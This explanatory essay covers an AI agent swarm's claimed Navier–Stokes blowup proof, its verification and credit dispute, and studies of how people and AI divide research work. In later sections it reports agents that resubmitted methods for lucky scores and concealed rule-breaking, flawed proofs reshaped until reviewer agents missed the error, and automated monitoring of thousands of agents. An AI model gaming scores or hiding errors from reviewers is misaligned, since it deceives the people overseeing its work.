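| D | Repeating, like a tiled pattern | Any smooth force | Some flow breaks down |

On 8 September, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) to have proved statements C and D. The result does not refute A or B, which assume no external force, because a flow might break down only when such a force acts on it.

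The proof is OpenAI's 166-page manuscript *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*. In it, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it in a limited region for a limited time. As time approaches 1, the fluid's highest speed grows without bound while its total energy stays finite.

### Building a flow that breaks down

Any volume-preserving flow satisfies the equations under some outside force. A mathematician can choose the flow first, work out the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms, and define the force as the remainder. If the flow blows up, the force usually blows up too, but the problem requires a smooth force. The difficulty is finding a flow whose terms grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

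OpenAI's flow is a vortex that shrinks into an increasingly thin column. Let τ be the time left before the blowup and h a fixed positive number below 1/100. The core of the vortex then changes as follows:

- radius ∝ τ^(1/2)
- height ∝ τ^(1/2 − h)
- speed ∝ τ^(−1/2 − h)

The core's volume is proportional to the radius squared times the height, or τ^(3/2 − h). Its kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, or τ^(1/2 − 3h), which shrinks to zero, so the speed can become infinite without infinite energy. If h is 0.005 and the time left falls by a factor of 100, the speed rises about tenfold and the volume falls by a factor of about 980. The core's energy therefore falls by a factor of about nine.

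The core nearly balances by itself, but the region around it, where the vortex joins slower fluid outside, does not. Holding the flow together there would take a force that becomes infinite. The construction instead adds brief ripples that run in rings around the core. A tiny outside force starts each ripple, the difference in speed between neighbouring layers makes it grow, and viscosity eventually damps it. On average, the ripples carry the momentum needed to cancel the infinite part of the force. Further corrections remove the smaller errors.

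### From the first prompts to the proof

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few others. Each agent could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The researchers divided the agents into groups, and agents exchanged messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove smoothness (versions A and B) while others tried to disprove it (versions C and D).

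The researchers also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that solutions to these equations can blow up with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. When a further-trained version of the model became available during the run, they switched the agents to it.

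At first the researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and put these into new prompts for the others. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared the team's role to a bumble bee cross-pollinating the groups. The group that found the proof had received such prompts. PaCoRe also passes conclusions from one round to the next, but its software follows a fixed schedule, while here people decided when to share insights and where to send more agents.

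Keeping the groups apart at first may have prevented the copying that Gu and colleagues found in chains of attempts. OpenAI has not reported a comparison run without the sharing, so the effect of the sharing is unknown.

The proof was finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, the language AlphaProof used, and verify it.

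### What the totals amount to

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Dividing OpenAI's totals for the Navier–Stokes work by that number gives these averages.

| Quantity | Total | Per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 13 million |
| Messages | 2.7 million | 270 |
| Running time | Up to 880,000 hours | Up to 88 hours |

The token total is about 72,000 times what PaCoRe uses on a contest problem at its highest setting. On average, the agents wrote about 48,000 tokens, roughly the length of one PaCoRe attempt, for every message they sent, so they did a lot of work between messages. This average is rough because smaller groups also worked on the problem and the number of agents changed during the run.

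At 2,000 hours a year, 880,000 agent-hours would be 440 working years. This is an upper limit, because the 88 hours count from the first launch and must overlap with the Euler run. Back to back, the two runs would take 138 hours, too long to fit between 1 and 5 September. If the large group reached full size only after the Euler proof, it ran at full size for at most about 38 hours, which is 380,000 agent-hours, or 190 working years.

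Neither figure converts into human effort. An agent's 13 million tokens are roughly ten million words, which would take a person about 650 hours just to read at 250 words a minute. By that standard, an agent-hour contains far more work than a human hour. But the agents were copies of the same model, so many may have repeated one another's ideas, and a mathematician might have quickly seen that a line of work was hopeless. METR's human completion times avoid this problem, but nobody had finished this task, and nobody has counted the hours mathematicians spent on it.

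OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates $6 million to $10 million, based on the price of OpenAI's most advanced public model. That is $600 to $1,000 per agent, and the total would employ 60 to 100 mathematicians for a year at an assumed $100,000 each. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the model, and OpenAI's own cost per token may be well below its list price.

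It's also unclear how many agents the problem needed. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the upper limit for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI has not reported what 100 agents would have achieved on Navier–Stokes if given the Euler proof, or how far the newer version of the model would have got without the extra agents. The run therefore shows that this amount of search was enough, but not that less would have failed.

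### How mathematicians had searched

Mathematicians had been exploring several approaches in parallel for years, sharing their results in published papers. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated fluid in a cylinder whose two halves spun in opposite directions, and found a flow that appeared to make the Euler equations blow up. Computer-assisted methods then became the main approach, according to Quanta Magazine. But Hou and Luo's result left open whether the fluid would break down without touching the cylinder's walls.

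Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach in his 2021 doctoral dissertation. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, build a flow from an infinite series of layers, none of which blows up alone. By 2023 they had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but adding the layers together made the outside force rough, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. Making the force smooth was the main remaining step in their approach.

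Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's work relied heavily on theirs, and Fefferman calls the two men the heroes of the story. The history section of OpenAI's manuscript does not name them. It cites earlier work on the Euler equations by Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi for the use of ripples to supply missing momentum. The agents could read published papers on the stored copy of the internet, so the run should count as a continuation of the human search.

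The closest human precedent for the way the agents worked is probably the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians tackle a problem together in public. Timothy Gowers started the first one on his blog in 2009, asking people to post small ideas as they had them instead of working alone until they had a result. The aim was a new proof of a theorem about noughts and crosses in many dimensions, which says that any large enough share of the squares on such a board must contain a complete line. By Gowers and Michael Nielsen's count, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments in 37 days, and by then Gowers was confident they had a proof.

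A later Polymath project worked on the gaps between prime numbers. Yitang Zhang had proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Participants improved different parts of the argument and, with the help of a new method from James Maynard, lowered the figure to 246. This problem suited a crowd because everyone could see at once whether a suggestion lowered the number.

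The 27 people in the first project averaged about 30 comments each in five weeks, while the agents averaged 270 messages each in less than four days. A participant could read all 800 comments, but no person could read 2.7 million messages in that time, so the agents needed groups and summaries. The mathematicians had different training, which made them less likely than copies of one model to share a blind spot. Other mathematicians can also learn from Polymath's failed attempts, which are public, while OpenAI's announcement came with the finished proof and its Lean code.

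### What Lean certifies

Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from its basic rules and from results it has already checked, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the proof or how confident either was. OpenAI's run used Lean only after the agents had their proof. During the search, the agents had to judge which ideas were worth pursuing without a complete formal proof to check.

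People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Suppose OpenAI's Lean statement required the force to be smooth only until the moment of blowup. The theorem would then be almost trivial, because one could choose a flow that is smooth until it blows up and solve the equation for the force, which would be smooth until the same moment. Lean would accept a proof, but the Millennium problem would still be open. To rule out such a mistake, a mathematician has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the whole proof.

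Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that OpenAI's Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seem to agree the result is correct.

A fuller independent check is possible, and one was done for another Millennium problem in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that members of the Lean community confirmed that the formal statement matched the hypothesis and ran the proof through several independent checkers. They finished within a day, which shows how little human understanding such a check requires. They worked from an exported copy so that malicious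 code in the original files could not affect the result.

### What readers learned from the 166 pages

Mathematicians value a proof partly for ideas they can use on other problems, and OpenAI's manuscript was at first a disappointment in this respect. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that it does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain how the ideas connect, and that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". He expected it to help the field after serious rewriting.

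Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai have since done some of that rewriting. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) covers the first half of the argument, the shrinking vortex and the conditions around it. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution, although they introduce a simpler model to explain how the inner core works. Part I runs to at least 179 pages, longer than OpenAI's entire manuscript. In November they completed the account with the ripples in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026). Rewriting a proof that the system found in four days thus took specialists months.

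Other mathematicians are already building on the theorem. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) clears a small region in an ordinary smooth flow and puts a shrunken copy of OpenAI's solution there. This shows that changing any smooth force by an arbitrarily small amount, by some measures of size, can make the flow blow up. The argument depends on OpenAI's theorem being true but doesn't require a full understanding of its proof.

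The complaint in NPR's headline, "Humanity learned nothing", was therefore fair in September but is too strong now. Mathematicians criticised the manuscript for explaining the result poorly, which a longer search for a proof would not have fixed.

### Who was first, and what OpenAI knew

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They published it just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to Quanta Magazine, they had wanted more time to make it readable but felt they had to hurry after word of their progress reached OpenAI.

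OpenAI acknowledges that the pair reached that result first, and claims priority for itself on Navier–Stokes. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Buckmaster told NPR that he believes OpenAI had been tipped off about the pair's approach, and described the evidence as circumstantial.

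The two sides also give different accounts of their talks before the announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI says it offered to release the results at the same time and recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement.

The dispute affects what the run shows about search. If OpenAI knew the approach, its agents completed a programme that others had nearly finished, which is easier than finding a promising route among many. OpenAI's proof of the unforced Euler result is some evidence of independent work, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved only the forced version. But even by OpenAI's account, the rumour prompted the effort, and believing that someone has solved a problem makes it much easier to justify spending millions of dollars on it. An independent review of the dated prompts and agents' messages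 could show when the decisive ideas appeared and where they came from.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that the episode could have shown how well people and AI can work together but had become a "scrappy, messy battle" because of human decisions. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone but raises questions about authorship, credit and access to research tools.

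OpenAI responded later that month by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help review and share new results. Its members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement. The group can help with unreadable papers, but it will not advise OpenAI on how fast to pursue new mathematics, so it has no say over another race like this one. Axios identifies another problem the group may not solve: whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

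### Where the claim stands

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize, although its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), issued three days after OpenAI's claim, describes the problem as apparently settled. The prize rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. In December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defended this slow process and treated understanding, as well as correctness, as part of acceptance. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

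Specialists have a separate reservation about the outside force. According to Scientific American, the problem is solved as written, but many experts have in mind a fluid with nothing pushing it, and some may see the force as a loophole. The force in OpenAI's proof is smooth but not analytic. An analytic function's values near one point determine it everywhere, so a force that is zero in one region and nonzero in another cannot be analytic.

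*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), by Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol, proves that flows sharing certain properties with OpenAI's stay smooth if the force is analytic. A force of zero is analytic, so these flows cannot blow up without an external force. To settle the unforced version of the problem, the one many experts care about, mathematicians need a different kind of flow or a proof that no flow blows up.

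Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed on 20 November to have found such a flow, in a 79-page paper on blowup with no outside force. If they are right, versions A and B might be settled too, depending on the space their flow occupies. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* adds that nobody outside the team had checked the claim at the time. For now, the claim has much weaker support than OpenAI's theorem.

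### Successes with and without a denominator

A single solved problem does not show how often a system succeeds unless we also know what else it tried, which OpenAI's account partly covers. The company tried all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. It spent 130 billion of its 300 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and the rest on other problems, including Euler. One in six is not a fair success rate, though, because the researchers moved agents away from the other five Millennium problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

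Repeating a successful search is more informative. *OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture* (2026) describes a proof from May 2026. When given more computation, OpenAI's model found the proof again in up to 48% of attempts. At that rate, at least one of seven independent attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The proof was therefore not a fluke, but the 48% rate applies to a problem that the model had already solved. OpenAI has not published a similar figure for Navier–Stokes, where each attempt might cost millions of dollars.

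Tests that fix the list of problems in advance avoid this kind of selection. Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection includes a set of 68 problems from Paul Erdős. AI systems solved two (3%) on a fixed budget and reportedly five (7%) across all attempts. Only the first figure measures what a given amount of search achieves. The second is a form of coverage, which can only rise as more people try more systems.

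Results on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers, suggest the opposite. Epoch AI corrected the set in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across FrontierMath. GPT-6 Astra then solved about 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected tier, or 98%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Both this score and the 3% can be accurate. Someone had already solved every Tier 4 problem, so each answer was within reach of known methods. That isn't guaranteed for an open problem, and the Erdős set may include some that no current mathematician or machine could solve.

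In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The collection is much better evidence of broad ability than one famous theorem, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. A model that tried 1,000 problems to produce 722 correct results would be far more reliable than one that tried 100,000, yet the published collections could look the same. To distinguish between them, readers would need a list of the problems the model tried, the computation it spent on each, and the number of results that mathematicians or Lean later rejected.

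## What people add when the machine is the stronger solver

People directed the agents in the Navier–Stokes run, but without a comparison run nobody can tell how much difference their direction made. A proper test measures a person alone, a machine alone and the two together on the same task.

Someone or something has to choose the problem, generate possible solutions, check them, and decide what to do with the results. A person may help with one of these steps and hinder another.

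### Freestyle chess

In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament in which anyone could team up with other players or computers. *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) reprints Garry Kasparov's description of the rules from an essay he later wrote about the tournament. Several groups of grandmasters entered with several computers each. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

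The winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the computers to look very deeply into particular positions. *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes his conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The amateurs seem to have contributed mainly by choosing where to continue the search, which is the third part of any search in Newell and Simon's account.

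Chess skill counted for less once everyone had a computer. In an earlier match, Kasparov and his opponent could both consult one, and they drew 3–3. He wrote that the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

The 2005 tournament took place when the best people and the best programs were still close in strength. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls drawing matches against two leading programs in 2003. By 2010, he wrote, a $50 program could crush most grandmasters, and chess engines have become much stronger since. The tournament result therefore cannot show that a person still improves on a modern engine. To find out, organisers would have to enter the same engine with and without a person, give both entries equal hardware and time, and play enough games to rule out luck.

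### A person, a machine and both together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average. If it is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

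On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss depended on the task and on whether the person or the AI was stronger.

| Comparisons | Combination against the better of person or AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
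| Person better than AI when alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The effect of the person's strength relative to the AI's is much clearer. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

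In one experiment, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People alone identified 81% of bird images correctly, and 90% with the AI's help. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

The hotel reviews left plenty of room for improvement. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the bird images. These figures measure coverage, while the person's job was selection. Under the same assumption, and if people kept every answer on which both agreed, they chose correctly in about 86% of the bird cases where only one was right, but in only about 60% of such review cases. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of those review cases.

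Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did a similar review of generative AI studies. AI agents found and read the studies, and the researchers audited samples of 30 papers at each stage. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also included AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The confidence intervals of the two reviews overlap, so the loss has not necessarily grown.

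Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation. The earlier review found no significant effect, but it included just three experiments with subtasks assigned in advance. The newer review covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, and its average mixes many systems, so it is a weak guide to how people would do with the strongest reasoning models of 2026.

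The 2024 review also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI system can do alone, which may include much research.

### Generating solutions

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested people's and agents' ideas for reducing the same unwanted behaviours in small language models, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false belief. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote training methods, tested them and shared the results on a leaderboard.

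The human participants were 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas. On all seven behaviours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The scoring put anyone with only one try at a disadvantage. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. These fractions were combined with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An agent could see such a failure and fix it, but the human researchers could not revise their ideas. On three behaviours, no human idea that preserved the model's general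 abilities scored above zero.

The agents also had many more attempts, producing about 150 scored methods for each behaviour while people produced about four. If the methods were all equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the agents would have the top one about 97% of the time, and would win on all seven behaviours about four times in five. For both of these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that a large automated search can find useful methods, but not that an agent's typical idea is better than a researcher's.

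However, the agents' search was cheap. Each agent's model calls cost about $4 an hour, so running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the graphics chips. The study paid researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

A second experiment tested human guidance more directly. The researchers started 30 new runs from one human idea each, which the agents had to implement first but could then change or abandon. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results. Both sets of agents had read the same published research, so the experiment tested only the value of an extra suggestion at the start, not of human knowledge in general.

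Mathematicians have had more success when they could step in later. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a coordinating agent first agrees on a question with the user, then starts several lines of work in parallel. Reviewer agents have to approve each report. The user can read partial results and send new instructions while the agents work.

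Marc Lackenby used it on an open question about finite groups. Mathematicians can describe a group by a few generators and a list of rules. For example, the group with two elements has one generator, a, and the rule a² = 1. Without the rule, the powers of a never repeat, so the group is infinite. The question was whether every finite group has a description in which removing any single rule makes the group infinite.

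The system tried to prove and disprove this at the same time. One line of work produced a proof, and a reviewer agent found a gap in it. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy was very clever and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote out a complete proof, which he generalised. Because he knew the field, he could rescue an attempt that an automatic filter might have thrown away.

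Lackenby's success is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Google DeepMind chose which cases to present and acknowledges that other users found the system less helpful. Zheng and colleagues do not report what the system would have done with Lackenby's problem without his intervention.

Working without people, the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the original version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, while its underlying model scored 19%. The gain came from the extra computation and the way the agents were organised. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the problems in the corrected version.

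### Choosing the problem and the approach

People chose the problem in all of these studies, so none of them can show whether a machine would choose well. The choice can matter a great deal. In the alignment experiment, people selected the behaviours and benchmarks, and the search succeeded partly because they gave it several different targets. When agents worked to improve only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over to other tests.

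Framing a problem also takes knowledge. Gergely Bérczi, another user of Google DeepMind's system, wrote a note covering the background to his conjectures, the known methods, and a possible direction suggested by earlier work with a different AI system. The agents found that one conjecture was false in its two smallest cases and corrected it. They also produced proposed proofs of two conjectures, but mathematicians were still checking these proofs when the paper appeared.

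After choosing a problem, a researcher still has to choose an approach and recognise when it is failing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The questions were about the personas that language models adopt and how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar kinds of data.

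For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and additional graphics chips. It ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken servers and did all the other engineering except for one software bug, which the researchers repaired. The original authors graded its papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

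The authors may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had their own preferred approaches. But their criticisms were specific. One author objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents often started with sensible ideas, close to those the authors had first considered, but gave up on them after small tests. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both runs left more than half the budget for model calls unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same problems.

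In the alignment experiment, agents did well without human direction, perhaps because each method received a score after about half an hour of training. The agents could quickly discover a poor choice and try again. An open research question has no such score, so the agent has to judge whether a failed test refutes an idea or was too small. Two papers are a small sample, but this difference would explain why the same model did well in one setting and badly in the other.

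Models seem to be getting better at smaller choices. gentic.news summarises a test at Anthropic that compared the next step a researcher took with the one a model proposed. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a secondhand account of a company's own test, and picking the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing a project.

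### Checking solutions

When a program such as Lean can check every step, a person doesn't have to be the better mathematician to trust a proof. Without one, checking can be the slowest part of the work. Zheng and colleagues point out that a system can produce a 20-page proof in minutes, but an expert may need days to verify it.

Programming at Anthropic has run into the same problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint as Claude produced more code. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, agents that write ten times faster cut the total from 10 hours to 2.8. The total can't fall below two hours unless review also gets faster.

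Agents can do some of the checking. A reviewer agent found the gap that Lackenby repaired in the proof, and the system later found two minor issues in his revised paper. But an agent that has to pass review may learn to hide a mistake instead of fixing it. Zheng and colleagues saw flawed arguments change over several rounds until the reviewer agents could no longer detect the error. People also found these arguments hard to untangle.

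Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents' automated reviews contained many of the objections that human experts raised, but listed the serious ones beside many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The experts contributed by recognising which objection undermined the whole paper. Both papers were poor, so it is unclear how well the automated reviewers could have recognised good work.

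Some checks look for cheating as well as mistakes. In the alignment experiment, monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and others concealed that they had broken a rule.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest in research without a reliable test, because people and agents may miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a wrong result. The paper doesn't measure this, but the losses in Vaccaro and colleagues' first review make it more plausible, since people who were weaker than the AI often failed to tell when it was wrong.

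### What the laboratories say people still do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measurements of how much of their own research AI now does. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition assumes a person has already chosen and specified the task.

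By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio counts running time, not useful results. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

Anthropic rates AI's role in its AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic reports no fully autonomous work, in which Claude would find a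 problem, solve it and deploy the solution without human involvement.

The 26% is a share of work, so it does not mean Claude makes 26% of the decisions or research goes 26% faster. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's 3.1, which measures something else.

Each company took its own measurements. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and Anthropic relied on internal records such as Slack messages. Staff estimates are no more certain. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was about fourfold, according to gentic.news. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, cites evidence that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research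 and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators a level of access to internal data comparable to its employees', which could let them check how the company classifies its work.

Human supervision can also be thin. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time. One automated monitor screens their actions in advance, and another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person, so people depend on software to show them the right ones.

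OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. It offers no test of whether people make these decisions better than its models would. Kirgis and colleagues provide a little evidence on a simpler decision, when to stop. Their agents declared the work finished with money left, although the agents' own reviews still recommended rejection. Deciding whether to release a powerful model is different because it depends on what people want and what risks they accept, and skill at solving problems does not by itself give anyone the authority to make that decision.

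## Who decides what large-scale search is used for

OpenAI's researchers chose the Navier–Stokes problem and moved agents to it from other problems without needing outside permission. The Fields medallists who criticised "misaligned goals" could object only afterwards. A proof mostly affects mathematicians, but a company or government could also use a search to find flaws in other people's software or design a weapon.

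Some researchers argue that large-scale search will concentrate power. They reason that more computation produces better answers, that a few firms control the computers and the best models, and that people who use AI need fewer human collaborators, so fewer people can refuse to help.

### Paying for better answers

For the first few years of AI chatbots, everyone could get much the same quality of help for about a dollar a day. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that test-time compute ends this, because users with more money can buy more of it and get better answers. OpenAI soon charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most computation. Google launched Deep Think in August 2025 in a plan that cost about $250 a month, and even its subscribers got a weaker version than the one that had won gold at the Olympiad. By NPR's estimate, the Navier–Stokes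 search cost as much as 2,000 to 3,300 years of that subscription.

One objection is that prices fall quickly, so an answer that only a rich user can afford this year may be cheap in two years. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped five- to tenfold a year, and PaCoRe's small model matched GPT-5 on a mathematics contest.

Falling computation prices help people with small budgets work on problems that can wait, such as an old conjecture. They help less in a race, such as finding a software flaw before its owner fixes it, because richer competitors benefit too. If prices fall tenfold, someone with $100 can buy a search that used to cost $1,000, but someone with $10,000 can buy one that used to cost $100,000. The gap in their results closes only where extra computation no longer helps.

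Extra computation does stop helping in many areas. Ord notes that many search techniques reach a plateau that no amount of computation gets past, although companies keep finding ways to raise it. Extra computation helps most when someone can check a solution objectively, as in some mathematics and programming. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such check, and they used less than half of their budget for model calls. The first premise is therefore stronger for tasks with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer, than for tasks without one, such as judging which economic policy will do the most good over twenty years.

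### Who holds the computers and the unreleased models

A long search also ties up computers that could be answering other questions. Suppose a firm can run a million copies of a model at once, each working on a different question. If it spends 100 times as much computation on each question, it can work on only 10,000 questions at a time. Whoever controls the computers then has to decide which questions get the long search.

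Companies can also use search to train stronger models that outsiders never see. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that started with no knowledge of Go. Two copies of its network played 25,000 games against each other, using Monte Carlo tree search to find better moves than the network would have picked alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the results of the games. The improved network played the next round, and the cycle repeated. After 40 days, the system had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, the network still reached 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional.

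Ord is unsure whether the same cycle would work for language models. If it did, a company could make its best model much stronger without outsiders knowing, since the EU's AI Act, as he reads it, requires oversight only once a company deploys a model. Outsiders already learn about some important models late. For example, OpenAI described the internal model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof only when it announced the result.

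A company can release a model without giving everyone all of its abilities. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI planned to limit the full functions to a small group of testers. The restriction makes misuse harder, but it also lets a private company choose which defenders get its strongest tool.

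The main objection to this second premise is that anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that these models trailed the best closed models by only about four months, but the comparison cannot include models that companies have kept secret. Users who download a model also avoid only the cost of training it and still have to pay for the computers that run the search. A university could download a model as good as the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof and still be unable to run 10,000 copies of it.

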